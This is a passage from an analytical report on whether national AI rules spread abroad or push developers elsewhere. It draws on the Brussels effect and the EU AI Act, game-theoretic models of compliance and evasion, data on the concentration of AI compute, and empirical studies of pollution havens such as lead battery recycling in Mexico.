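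The economists compared these two groups of cars on the American market. Fuel economy had followed parallel trends in both groups before the subsidy, but afterwards it improved faster in the models also sold in Japan. The economists estimate that the subsidy improved those models' fuel economy in America by 8.65%, about a third of the 25.2% improvement in Japan.

That third had a large effect on emissions because Americans buy many cars and drive them far. Ito and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for the responses of competing carmakers, carbon dioxide emissions fell 4.04 times as much across both countries as in Japan alone. The United States saved about three tonnes for every tonne saved in Japan, a leakage rate of roughly −3.

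This is strong evidence that one country's policy can improve products in another. The link was mainly between cars that came from the same place and went to different markets. That makes the evidence more relevant to AI, because a developer can train one base model and sell access to it in many countries.

But American drivers benefit from a car that burns less fuel, so V may have been very low or even negative. Refusing to help with cyberattacks makes a model no more useful to most customers, and less useful to some. The Japanese policy was also a subsidy, so carmakers could ignore it and still sell their cars. A mandatory rule would put more pressure on firms to comply in the strict country, but it could lead them to withhold the product there.

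### A forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung have applied the theory to AI most fully. They published their forecast in August 2022, while governments were still negotiating the contents of the AI Act, and based it mainly on the European Commission's April 2021 draft.

Siegmann and Anderljung's five determinants follow Bradford's conditions with some changes. One is the added requirement that, besides being large, the market be served by a few multinational firms. EU chemical rules spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, but EU metal rules did not because most metal companies sell within one region. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market and expected large multinational firms to dominate the industry.

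They expected the EU's rules to be stricter than American ones and thought its regulatory capacity was good in theory. The draft rules allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the Commission planned for only 1 to 25 extra staff in each member state to enforce them.

Siegmann and Anderljung also separated the inelasticity of demand inside the EU, which affects whether a firm stays in that market, from inelasticity outside it, which affects whether the firm can sell the compliant version there without losing customers. The highest official estimate of the draft's compliance cost was 17% of the cost of developing a high-risk system. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that this would make European customers give up AI, but thought it might lead some firms to launch elsewhere first.

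The last determinant is the cost of keeping separate versions, which depends on how early a developer has to split, or "fork", the product. If a rule affects the training data, the developer has to fork early and may need to train two models, so D is high. A late fork costs little. When European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can just as easily show only its European customers a notice that they are talking to a chatbot.

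| Part of the draft Act | Would firms apply it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | Likely | Makers usually sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance might require changes to training |
| Systems for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | It depends on whether buyers elsewhere see compliance as a sign of quality |
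| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, but weakly | A notice is cheap to show everywhere and cheap to show only in Europe |
| Credit scoring, policing and border control | Unlikely | Governments and regional firms are the main users |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition by police | Unlikely | The bans apply mainly to governments |

For high-risk systems, they thought requirements on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were reasonably likely to spread, because a developer does much of that work only once. They were less sure about human oversight requirements, because a firm may need more staff as it gains customers. Data rules might or might not spread. Developers clean their datasets early, so a separate European version would have to split off early, which favours keeping one version for all markets. But if the law requires data that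 represents Europeans, a developer may have to train a separate model for Europe anyway.

The bans, the strictest part of the draft, were among the provisions least likely to spread. A firm can obey a ban by keeping the product out of Europe, which leaves it with no compliant version to sell elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung saw two exceptions, in which a firm might redesign a product to avoid a ban or a ban might damage the product's reputation abroad. Apart from these cases, their forecast suggests that testing and paperwork would improve around the world, but not that the systems European lawmakers considered most dangerous would disappear.

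The forecast is least certain for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. The original draft did not mention them. One proposed amendment would have exempted them unless their makers intended them for high-risk uses, while another would have imposed duties on many of them. The prediction in the table depended on which approach was adopted and on whether developers could comply by adjusting a finished model instead of retraining it. Because it was a forecast, it does not show whether AI firms actually shipped one version.

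### How other governments come to copy a rule

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure Brussels effect. The simplest is that other countries copy the EU's law. Bradford says in her 2021 interview that European laws are easy to copy because they are detailed and exist in many languages, which helps countries with few specialist officials.

The EU can also promote its approach in international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It can pressure other governments through trade requirements, though Siegmann and Anderljung thought this implausible for the AI Act because the draft had little reach beyond the EU's borders. Vogel described the fourth channel, lobbying by compliant firms.

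Bradford relies heavily on this lobbying to explain how a de facto effect becomes law, but there is little evidence of it for EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung found that such lobbying was common for American and Californian rules but had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme.

They expected mainly smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy its AI laws. They thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government, because China had borrowed from European laws before, but they doubted that China would limit its own government's use of AI. Records show which governments did copy AI laws, but a similar law is weak evidence of copying by itself, since two governments can respond to the same problem independently.

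Copying matters because the de facto effect gives people abroad no legal protection. A developer that sells its compliant model everywhere can bring back the original as soon as D falls below V.

### Whether strict rules can repay their cost

The Harvard economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive. Under the Porter hypothesis, a strict rule prompts firms to look for cleaner methods, which also turn out to be more efficient, and the savings cover the costs of compliance and research. Firms in the strict country also gain experience and patents before their competitors' governments bring in similar rules.

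For example, a factory banned from dumping a solvent might develop a way to recover it and save more on new solvent than it spent on the equipment.

The hypothesis has a weak version, that strict rules lead to more innovation, and a strong one, that they improve a firm's business performance. Reviews of the research find support for the weak version and mixed evidence for the strong one. In 2014, economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, studied its members and found no lasting effect on productivity from tighter environmental policy. That result counts against both the hope that strict rules will pay for themselves and the fear that they do permanent damage.

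There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the strong version. If a cleaner method saves money, a firm has a reason to adopt it without a law. Managers do miss such opportunities, and a rule may sometimes push them towards one, but a government can't assume it always will. Abiri's claim that environmental standards led to Tesla and BYD is an argument of this kind, but two successful companies are weak evidence about the average firm.

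If the strong version held for AI, compliance would cost nothing overall, no developer would leave to avoid it, and foreign developers would adopt the same methods to save money. The weak version supports the view that standards spread, but more modestly. Research into cheaper safety methods would lower V, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to encourage such research. In the example of the banned feature, the developer would switch to one version if it found a safe design that lowered V from 12 to below 1.

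Bradford points out that firms also have an incentive to develop technology that makes their products easier to divide, and a company like Google might eventually separate its European data. A strict rule therefore encourages two kinds of research, with opposite effects on whether firms apply the rule abroad. We can't tell from the Porter hypothesis which will advance faster.

### Whether a buyer can set the standard

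The main objection to a Brussels effect for frontier AI is that the EU buys these models but makes few of them. The leading developers are American and Chinese. A government that hosts none of these developers has less chance to see how they work, and if one withholds a model, local businesses may have no equally good substitute.

The usual reply is that the effect depends on access to customers, not on where production takes place. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* lists Europe's position as the world's largest importer of digital services among the main drivers of the effect, along with its relatively open markets and the lack of alternative global standards. In Bradford's theory, imports give the EU its power, since a foreign firm with nothing to sell there could ignore its rules. Being mainly a buyer also means the EU has few frontier developers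 for strict rules to drive away.

The reply is right about products, but a frontier developer can also train a dangerous model, use it inside its own laboratory and never offer it to Europeans. If the risk comes from that internal use, the company's European customers give the EU no leverage over it.

A developer will also change only so much to keep those customers. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of its profit, which is close to the estimates of Europe's share of the AI market that Siegmann and Anderljung collected. A change that cut its profit in the rest of the world by a quarter would cost it as much as leaving Europe, so it would never make that change worldwide, however expensive it was to keep two versions. To keep its European customers, it might adopt a testing requirement worldwide that slightly reduces what a model can do. If a rule made the model much less useful, the developer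 would make a separate version for Europe or not sell there.

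## The view that rules divide the market while most developers stay put

Some writers expect developers to keep their laboratories where they are and deal with each country's rules separately, complying in one market, dodging the rules in another and staying out of a third. On this view, strict national rules would neither drive most developers abroad nor create a common world standard. The view combines two claims, that developers will stay put and that what they offer will differ between markets, and either could be true without the other.

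### A game between a government and a developer

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies move in turn. Each country plays a "local" game with the companies that sell there:

1. The government decides whether to regulate an AI technology that it thinks harms its citizens.
2. If it does, the company complies or evades.
3. If the company evades, the government tolerates this or escalates, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
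4. If the government escalates, the company complies after all or withdraws from the market.

Evasion here includes using loopholes as well as secretly breaking the law.

The game can end in four ways. First, a country may leave the technology unregulated, because the harm looks small, industry has captured the regulator or enforcement would cost too much. Second, companies may comply and adapt their products to local rules, which Lancieri and colleagues consider the ideal result. Third, some companies may comply while others evade the rules, usually because the government lacks the skill or the will to close loopholes. Products that break the rules then stay on sale and compete with those that follow them. Fourth, companies may withdraw, as Google did from China when it would not accept the country's censorship laws. Withdrawal keeps the product away from citizens but may also deny them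 the best technology.

### Solving the game backwards

Lancieri and colleagues describe the moves in words, so the numbers here are made up to show what drives the result. Suppose a country's market is worth 10 to a developer, complying at once costs 4, and evading costs 1. A developer that evades and then complies after escalation pays 6 in all, including what it spent on evasion. In the second column below, complying at once costs 12 and complying late costs 14.

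| What happens | Developer's payoff if compliance costs 4 | Developer's payoff if compliance costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 6 | −2 |
| Evades, government tolerates it | 9 | 9 |
| Evades, then complies after escalation | 4 | −4 |
| Evades, then withdraws after escalation | −1 | −1 |
| Withdraws at once | 0 | 0 |

The way to solve such a game is to start from the last move. When compliance costs 4, a developer facing escalation gets 4 by complying and −1 by withdrawing, so it complies. One move earlier, the government escalates if stopping the evasion is worth more to it than the cost of enforcement. The developer can only guess at this. If it thinks the chance of escalation is p, evading is worth

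9(1 − p) + 4p = 9 − 5p

on average, while complying at once is worth 6. The developer therefore evades if it thinks p is below 0.6. At the first move, a government that expects to tolerate evasion has little reason to pass the rule at all, which is one way a country ends up with no regulation.

When compliance costs 12, more than the market is worth, the developer never complies. If the government escalates, the developer withdraws and loses only the 1 it spent on evasion. Evading is worth 9 − 10p and withdrawing at once is worth zero, so the developer evades if p is below 0.9 and otherwise leaves the market immediately. The more expensive rule has produced withdrawal, but it has also made the developer more willing to risk evasion, because complying is no longer profitable.

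In this example, escalation brings no fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through a similar choice with penalties, using figures in Indian rupees. A firm can spend 10 crore (100 million rupees) a year on compliance, or risk a penalty of 250 crore and a further 100 crore in reputational damage. With a 15% chance that a breach happens and the regulator punishes it, not complying costs 52.5 crore on average. The firm complies as long as that chance is above about 3%. With penalties this large, the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the penalty.

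In the AI example, where compliance costs 4, a fine of 10 would lower the threshold for evasion from 0.6 to 0.2. But if the developer could avoid the fine by withdrawing, it would, and the threshold would fall only to 0.3. Fines are therefore less of a threat to a developer with no offices or assets in the country.

The same developer can respond differently to the same rule in different countries. Suppose three countries adopt the rule that costs 4. The developer complies in the first, where the market is worth 10 and it puts the chance of escalation at 0.8. It evades in the second, where the market is also worth 10 but it puts the chance at 0.2. It withdraws from the third, where it again puts the chance at 0.8 but the market is worth only 3. If separate versions are cheap to maintain, its choice in one country doesn't affect what it sells in the other two.

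### Why Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation

Governments also respond to one another. In the "global" game, they compete for AI investment and sometimes try to export their rules, while companies play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues again describe four outcomes:

| Global outcome | What governments do | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Regulate separately and accept some arbitrage | Operate across borders at modest extra cost |
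| International harmonisation | Agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Often support this, to reduce compliance costs |
| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | One large jurisdiction regulates early and strictly | Apply its standard worldwide |
| Global fragmentation | Insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Build separate products or abandon markets |

They cite Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate as an example of unilateral imposition. For harmonisation, they point to competition law. One country can block a large international merger, so authorities had good reason to bring their review rules closer together.

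Lancieri and colleagues expect an outcome between the first and last rows, which they call "strategic fragmentation". Governments will insist on independence in the areas they care about most, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where they see a clear economic gain. They doubt that global harmonisation or a Brussels effect is likely in the short to medium term, because governments see AI as a source of geopolitical power and a target for industrial policy. China already has strict controls on training data and foreign AI systems. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, which Lancieri and colleagues read as a decision to align American rules with the interests of American industry.

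*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can exploit gaps between governments' rules, but if each government closes those gaps on its own terms, companies may face demands that no single product can meet. According to the article, this will likely push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though rivalry between governments will make even that difficult.

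The game is useful for sorting outcomes, but its four global outcomes cover almost everything that could happen, so it doesn't predict which one will occur. The case for fragmentation comes from the authors' reading of politics in early 2025. The United States has since become less permissive than they assumed, with its 2026 framework for frontier models. But this framework is very different from the AI Act, so it hasn't brought American and European rules much closer together.

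They also cite Meta and Apple, which have delayed or withheld AI models in Europe because of legal uncertainty. But a few prominent cases don't show how common withholding is.

In the local game, a developer can leave a market but can't move its laboratory. The game that Buscemi and colleagues used has the same limit. Lancieri and colleagues themselves think American deregulation could attract companies from stricter countries. The claim that most developers stay put therefore needs separate support.

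### What holds developers in place

Some of that support comes from the scholar who named the Brussels effect. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, rejects the common explanation that strict rules are the reason Europe has so few large technology companies. In a summary of the article, Bradford offers five other reasons:

- Europe's market is split by language and national law. Amazon began by selling English-language books to a huge domestic market, and no European bookseller had an equivalent.
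- European start-ups can often raise their first money at home but have to look to American investors for later rounds.
- Bankruptcy laws punish failure more harshly, which discourages risky ventures.
- The United States has done more to attract skilled immigrants. Immigrants helped found 55% of its billion-dollar companies.
- Workers change jobs less easily in Europe. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, while several EU countries do.

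The timing supports her argument, since Amazon and Google were already giants when the GDPR began to apply in 2018. But three of her five reasons are largely matters of law. Her argument therefore suggests that rules on technology matter less than people think, and that rules on bankruptcy, immigration and employment matter more. It also explains where successful companies grew, but not whether an established company would leave after a costly new rule.

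On this view, AI developers need several scarce things at once, and few places have them all. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to track where AI chips are located. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories 9,946 data centres and estimates which serve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects figures on models, researchers and investment.

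| Measure | United States | Next largest shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | China, about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI data-centre capacity planned for 2030 | 73% | China 5%, United Kingdom 3% | Xie and colleagues |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 83% | Europe 6%, China 4% | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 models | China 30, South Korea 5 | Stanford HAI |
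| Leading AI researchers and inventors, 2025 | 42% | India 10%, Germany 9% | Stanford HAI |

The last row covers 21 countries and leaves out China. The investment figures also understate China's position because they omit state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The OECD finds a similar pattern in venture capital alone. American firms received about 75% of the world total for AI in 2025, and EU firms received 6%.

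Researchers are much more widely spread than money or chips. Switzerland and Singapore both have more researchers per person than the United States. A developer could staff a good laboratory in Zurich or Toronto, but would find it harder to raise billions of dollars and secure a very large data centre nearby. Access to computing power also depends heavily on a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also says that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, now have only a marginal share of AI clusters, largely because the big technology companies that build them are mostly American.

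Electricity limits the choice further. Xie and colleagues report that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Rather than wait, many developers are installing gas turbines at their data centres, and on-site generation may supply a fifth of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. A developer that is unwilling to wait for power is unlikely to give up a site that has it in order to avoid a safety report.

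Other countries are building too, but they started late. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expects gigawatt-scale projects in Australia and France to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

All this makes moving expensive, so a developer would gain from leaving only if a rule were very costly. But the concentration of AI in the United States doesn't show whether rules matter. The United States also has lighter AI rules than Europe, so we would expect much the same concentration if developers did move to regulatory havens.

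China is a better test, since it has strict controls and is still the second-largest producer of notable models, but its developers are mostly domestic firms with strong reasons to stay. California provides more limited evidence. Shortly before the governor signed SB 53, his office boasted in *Californication of AI?* (2025) that the state could protect public safety while its technology industry thrived. California received $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, over 75% of the American total, according to Stanford HAI. But SB 53 was not yet in force, and it mostly requires disclosure. The figure therefore shows how attractive California was before the law, and is little help in predicting how developers would react to a costlier one.

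### Whether a government would let a developer leave

A developer's home government may also prevent it from leaving. In Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Anders Woodruff argues that a frontier company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad to escape American control, and that the president could stop this without asking Congress. Export rules already cover advanced chips, even when a company moves its own chips rather than selling them. A law on international economic emergencies allows the president to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Woodruff thinks this could stop a company from transferring funds or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

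A frontier AI company could not easily leave the United States in secret. Doing so would be close to impossible because the company would need to move millions of chips, and smugglers move them in batches of a few thousand. If it abandoned its American assets, it would still need new chips, and the US government could press manufacturers not to supply them. The company would also lose its American investors and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

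If Woodruff is right, American developers can't credibly threaten to leave when Congress considers a new rule. But his argument depends on the government's willingness to act, and much of it applies only to the United States. Britain and France have far less power over the chip supply chain. And when a government forces a company to stay, the company's location doesn't show that it finds the rules tolerable.

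### Shifts that don't look like relocation

The distribution of AI computing power can change quickly without any developer moving, because so much of it is new. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, chips sold over the next three years will make up about 94% of all the AI computing power ever sold. If the American share of new chips also fell by four percentage points a year, from 72% to 68%, 64% and then 60%, the American share of the total would fall to about 62% after three years, even if every existing chip stayed where it was.

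A reader commenting on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues, much as Woodruff does, that over two years or more the location of new hardware matters, not the location of current hardware.

So far, published plans do not show AI data-centre capacity shifting away from the United States. In the inventory by Xie and colleagues, the American share rises from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030. Some other countries are growing faster from a small base. Xie and colleagues project that AI data centres will use 9.7 times as much electricity in India by 2030 and 8.1 times as much in Malaysia, compared with 4.7 times in the United States. But Britain grows faster than any of these, so fast growth is not a sign that a country is a haven from strict rules.

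The net inflow of AI researchers and inventors to the United States fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, although slightly more still arrive than leave. The cause may be immigration policy or better jobs elsewhere. Whatever the cause, access to skilled staff is now a weaker reason for developers to stay in the country.

AI itself may make developers less dependent on being near their staff. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that as AI agents take over more work, companies can move more of their labour from one data centre to another. Companies would then choose locations mainly for computing power, cheap electricity and favourable regulation, so rules would matter more than they do now. But computing power is one of the most concentrated of these factors, so in the near term this change could tie developers even more closely to the United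 States.

Companies can also move their data centres without moving their headquarters. heise online's *Missing Link* describes an emerging "hub-and-spoke" pattern in which technology companies put their headquarters where taxes are low and other offices where the talent is. They can train models away from both, as London-based Stability AI does. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate projects accounting for 48% of all the investment and 56% of the investment in AI-specific projects. It could not identify the operator for another quarter of the AI investment, so the American share of that investment may be higher.

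If a rule covers training, developers could avoid it by moving only the training abroad, which is a serious problem for the view that they stay put. An American company could keep its head office and researchers in California and train its riskiest model in a data centre it already runs in another country. A count of relocated companies would not include this move. Washington might block a company that tried to leave altogether, but it has allowed American firms to invest heavily overseas. Stanford HAI lists plans by Microsoft to invest $17.5 billion in India and by Google to invest $6.4 billion in Germany. Germany applies the AI Act, so companies have reasons other than lax rules to build abroad, including local customers.

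### The version that stays in use abroad

Even if every developer stays put, a divided market does little to prevent harm that crosses borders. Suppose a fifth of a model's users live in a strict country, and the developer gives them a safer local version. If each user of the original adds equally to a danger that can strike anywhere, such as cyberattacks, the rule removes a fifth of that danger. The leakage rate is zero, yet four-fifths of the danger remains, and the strict country's residents are still exposed to it.

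The actual reduction could be smaller, because people who want to cause harm can look for the unaltered version. Withdrawal has the same weakness, because attackers elsewhere can still use a model that has been removed from the strict country's shops and offices.

Meanwhile, the regulator would see full compliance at home. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that rules can appear successful while harm re-emerges in another part of the system. In a divided market, harm abroad would have continued throughout. A club of countries with common rules, like the ones Lancieri expects, would protect more people from local harms such as unfair hiring software. It would help much less against an attacker who needs access to only one dangerous model, unless it included nearly every country where developers offer such models.

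## Do regulated activities move? Evidence from factories, emissions and banks

Most AI laws are too new to have much of a record, but economists have spent decades studying whether factories and banks shift their business when governments tighten the rules. For a long time, factories didn't seem to. A 1995 survey led by the economist Adam Jaffe concluded that environmental rules cost polluting industries in the United States a great deal without noticeably changing the country's trade. In 2020 the World Bank considered the idea that polluters would flee to developing countries and wrote, "But this has not happened." Studies with better comparisons have since found that some activities move and others hardly do.

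### Why early studies found little

Early studies usually compared the strictness of rules in a country or industry with its exports or the foreign investment it attracted. Saleem and Gozgor (2026) explain why such comparisons can mislead in *Concerns about green regulation pushing industry to pollution havens may be overstated*.

Strict countries differ from lax ones in many other ways. Germany has a large chemical industry despite its strict pollution rules because it also has skilled engineers, good transport and reliable courts. A study that can't account for all these differences may find that strict countries attract dirty industry, and conclude that the rules don't drive any away. Economists call this problem unobserved heterogeneity.

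Governments also change rules in response to what industry does, a problem known as endogeneity. If a government tightens its standards because its steel mills are expanding and the air is getting worse, strictness and steel output rise together, even if the new standards are slowing the growth in output.

Averages can hide movement too. In an industry of ten equal-sized factories, for example, two dirty ones might spend 20% of their costs on controlling pollution and eight clean ones 2%, for an average of 5.6%. If a new rule raises the dirty factories' share to 30%, and both close because imports are now cheaper, the average falls to 2%. In official figures, imports would rise as the average share spent on pollution control fell, and a researcher who looked only at those figures would wrongly conclude that stricter rules reduce imports.

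Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, addressed these problems using American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. They predicted each industry's pollution-control costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated, instead of relying on the spending it reported. Those conditions affect how strictly a state regulates pollution but have little to do with any one industry's foreign trade. The industries whose costs rose most had the largest increases in net imports (imports minus exports). For the average industry, the pollution-haven effect, meaning the increase in net imports that Levinson and Taylor attributed to regulation, equalled about 10% of the growth in trade.

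### Counties under the Clean Air Act

Comparing factories within one country can also make the comparison fair. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits for common air pollutants, and polluting factories in counties above a limit came under stricter rules. To expand, such a factory had to install the cleanest equipment available, whatever the cost. From 1977 it also had to offset its new emissions by getting another local source to cut its own. A factory making the same product in a cleaner county faced much looser rules but had the same currency, courts and customers.

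Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, studied the Clean Air Act using 1.75 million plant records from five censuses of manufacturing between 1967 and 1987. He compared polluting plants with clean plants in the same county, and followed individual plants as their counties moved in and out of the Act's strict category. This let him separate the rules' effects from other shocks, such as the recession of the early 1980s, which hurt clean and dirty factories alike around Pittsburgh. He estimated that over 15 years the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to other counties. These losses were modest compared with American manufacturing as a whole.

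Job losses measured relative to other counties can overstate the national loss. Suppose two counties start with 100 factory jobs each. One loses 10 jobs because of a new rule, and 4 of those jobs move to the other. The gap between the counties is now 14 jobs, although the country has lost only 6. A comparison between regulated and unregulated places counts each relocated job twice, and can't by itself distinguish jobs that moved from jobs that disappeared.

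*The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential census data to link regulated plants to other plants that the same firms owned in unregulated counties. Over twenty years, employment at regulated plants fell by 26% and sales by 30%, relative to unregulated plants. The firms that owned regulated plants expanded at sites the rules did not cover. Unregulated counties near regulated ones also gained jobs.

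In their model of the national economy, about 60% of the gap was a decline in the regulated areas and about 40% was activity that had moved elsewhere. If the two sets of places had started with equal employment, that would be a leakage rate of about two-thirds. Even a rule with a lot of leakage can be worth having, since in the same model the rules saved about 10,500 lives a year and raised the prices of the regulated industries' goods by only 2%.

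Two details of this study matter for anyone looking for early signs of relocation. Firms with several plants produced roughly 80% of the output in the regulated industries, so most of the activity belonged to companies that already had other plants to move it to. The effects also took years to build up. Existing plants could often carry on much as before, but they had trouble making major expansions and gradually fell behind. Curtis and colleagues estimate that polluting industries in the regulated counties lost more than 200,000 jobs, about four times as many as Greenstone's estimates imply for the same type of pollution. They attribute the difference partly to Greenstone having estimated smaller, short-run effects.

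Moving production to the next county is easier than moving it to another country, so Curtis and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be an upper bound on how much polluting production moves to countries with weaker rules.

Hanna, in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinational firms from 1966 to 1999 to see whether regulation at home increased their activity abroad. Because the Clean Air Act burdened some firms much more than others, Hanna could compare them while controlling for firm characteristics and industry trends. The published version, from 2010, found that the Act led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by 9%. But the extra investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries, where rules were likely to be weakest.

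### Lead batteries in the United States and Mexico

Car battery recycling is the clearest case of a rule in a rich country pushing a dangerous activity into a poorer one. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) traces the shift from the United States to Mexico, using data from American air monitors and Mexican hospitals.

Most lead in new batteries comes from old ones. Recycling plants melt down the old batteries, and lead dust escapes unless the plants have good filters and enclosed buildings. Lead harms almost every organ, and young children and fetuses are most at risk. In January 2009 the EPA cut the amount of lead it allowed in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

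A treaty on hazardous waste made the effects easier to follow. Because the United States never ratified it, the country can export used batteries only to Canada and Mexico, with which it has separate agreements. Any recycling that moved to a poorer country therefore had to go to Mexico.

The new limit reduced lead levels in the United States. Before the change, levels averaged 0.549 micrograms at monitors near plants that were over the new limit. They then fell by 0.242 micrograms, or 44%, relative to levels near plants that already complied. Most of the plants over the limit were battery recyclers.

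Cleaner equipment accounted for only some of that improvement. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test dated the turning point to between May and August 2009, just after the new limit took effect. Of 15 American recycling plants operating in 2007, only 10 were still open at the end of 2014.

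The industry grew rapidly in Mexico. The table shows growth in value added, the value of a plant's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys.

| Growth in value added in Mexico | 2003–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery recycling | 62.2% | 243.2% |
| Other metal industries (average) | 77.5% | −2.2% |

Tanaka and colleagues measured the effect on health by comparing babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After 2009, the share born weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points more in the nearer group, where it had been 9.5%. The whole increase was among mothers who gave birth in Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer families. For them the rise was 4.8 points, from 12.8%, even when comparing women who used the same hospital in the same year. The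 researchers found no clear effect on births in private or other public hospitals.

The steps are convincing only when taken together. The timing fits at every stage, and there was no similar trend in births before 2009. But the link between the plants and the babies is indirect, because nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City. The study also didn't measure how much health improved around the American plants, so it can't show whether the rule did more good than harm across the two countries.

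The cost of compliance was not enormous. Consultants estimated it at $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants combined, or about $700,000 each. Johnson Controls had built a recycling plant in Mexico around 2004. In June 2009, months after the strict limit took effect, it announced a new one in South Carolina, the first in the United States for twenty years. A modern plant could evidently operate under the new standard. Older plants are more expensive to clean up, and sending batteries across the border was an easy alternative.

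### Which industries can move

Tanaka and colleagues warn that battery recycling may be unusual, because its pollution costs are high and both the batteries and the lead are easy to transport. Ederington, Levinson and Minier found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that most industries don't combine high pollution costs with ease of transport.

A study of 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992 compared each industry's spending on pollution control, as a share of the cost of materials, with its net imports. Across all industries, a 20% rise in an industry's pollution costs went with a rise of less than 1% in its net imports, too small to distinguish from chance.

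They tested three possible reasons for this result. One was that the United States trades mostly with other rich countries, which were also tightening their rules. This turned out to be right, since the response in trade with countries outside the OECD was about five times as large and statistically significant.

They also suspected that some industries can't move. They measured three obstacles: the cost of transporting the product, the amount of money tied up in buildings, and the benefit of being close to similar firms. Cement scores high on the first two, since it is heavy and its plants are expensive, while book publishing ties up little money in buildings. In industries that were hard to move on all three measures, a 10% rise in pollution costs increased net imports by about 0.4%, compared with about 3.2% in the most mobile industries.

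The remaining explanation, and the most popular, was that pollution control costs too little to matter. It averaged only about 1% of the cost of materials. If so, the industries with the highest pollution costs should have reacted most, but they seemed to react less than others. This difference largely disappeared once Ederington and colleagues allowed for how hard each industry was to move. The dirtiest industries tend to have the biggest and most expensive plants, which makes them harder to move.

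That finding undercuts the prediction of Copeland and Taylor's 1994 trade model that the dirtiest industries leave first. The model has no shipping costs or expensive plants to abandon, so only production cost determines where each good is made. In practice, high compliance costs give a firm a reason to move, but it may be unable to do so. Battery recycling was an exception. Secondary nonferrous metals, the category that covers recycled metals such as lead, had some of the lowest transport costs in the study.

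### Why recent studies of investment disagree

Newer research tracks investment across many countries, and its main results seem to contradict each other. *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments* (Chiappini and Gerard, 2025) finds that countries with strict environmental rules receive much less foreign investment. *Environmental regulation and FDI* (Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix, 2026), a Drexel University working paper, finds no effect on total foreign investment. Bialek and Weichenrieder (2021) find that German firms avoid building new plants in strict countries but are much more willing to buy existing ones there.

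| Study | What it covers | What stricter rules go with |
|---|---|---|
| Chiappini and Gerard | Value of foreign investment of all kinds, 111 countries of origin, 2001–2018 | 22.3% less investment coming in, for a rise of one standard deviation in strictness |
| Carril-Caccia and colleagues | 79,696 manufacturing projects from 75 countries, 2003–2018 | No clear change in total projects; 3% more acquisitions abroad for a 10% rise in strictness at home |
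| Bialek and Weichenrieder | German firms' investment abroad | Fewer new plants in polluting industries; a much smaller effect on acquisitions |
| Saleem and Gozgor | Trade between South Asia and rich countries, by industry | Weak signs of relocation, which fade under closer testing |

These studies measure different things. Chiappini and Gerard add up the value of all foreign investment, including large amounts in finance and insurance, which produce little pollution. Carril-Caccia and colleagues count manufacturing projects, so a small workshop counts as much as a large refinery. The value of investment can therefore fall while the number of projects stays the same.

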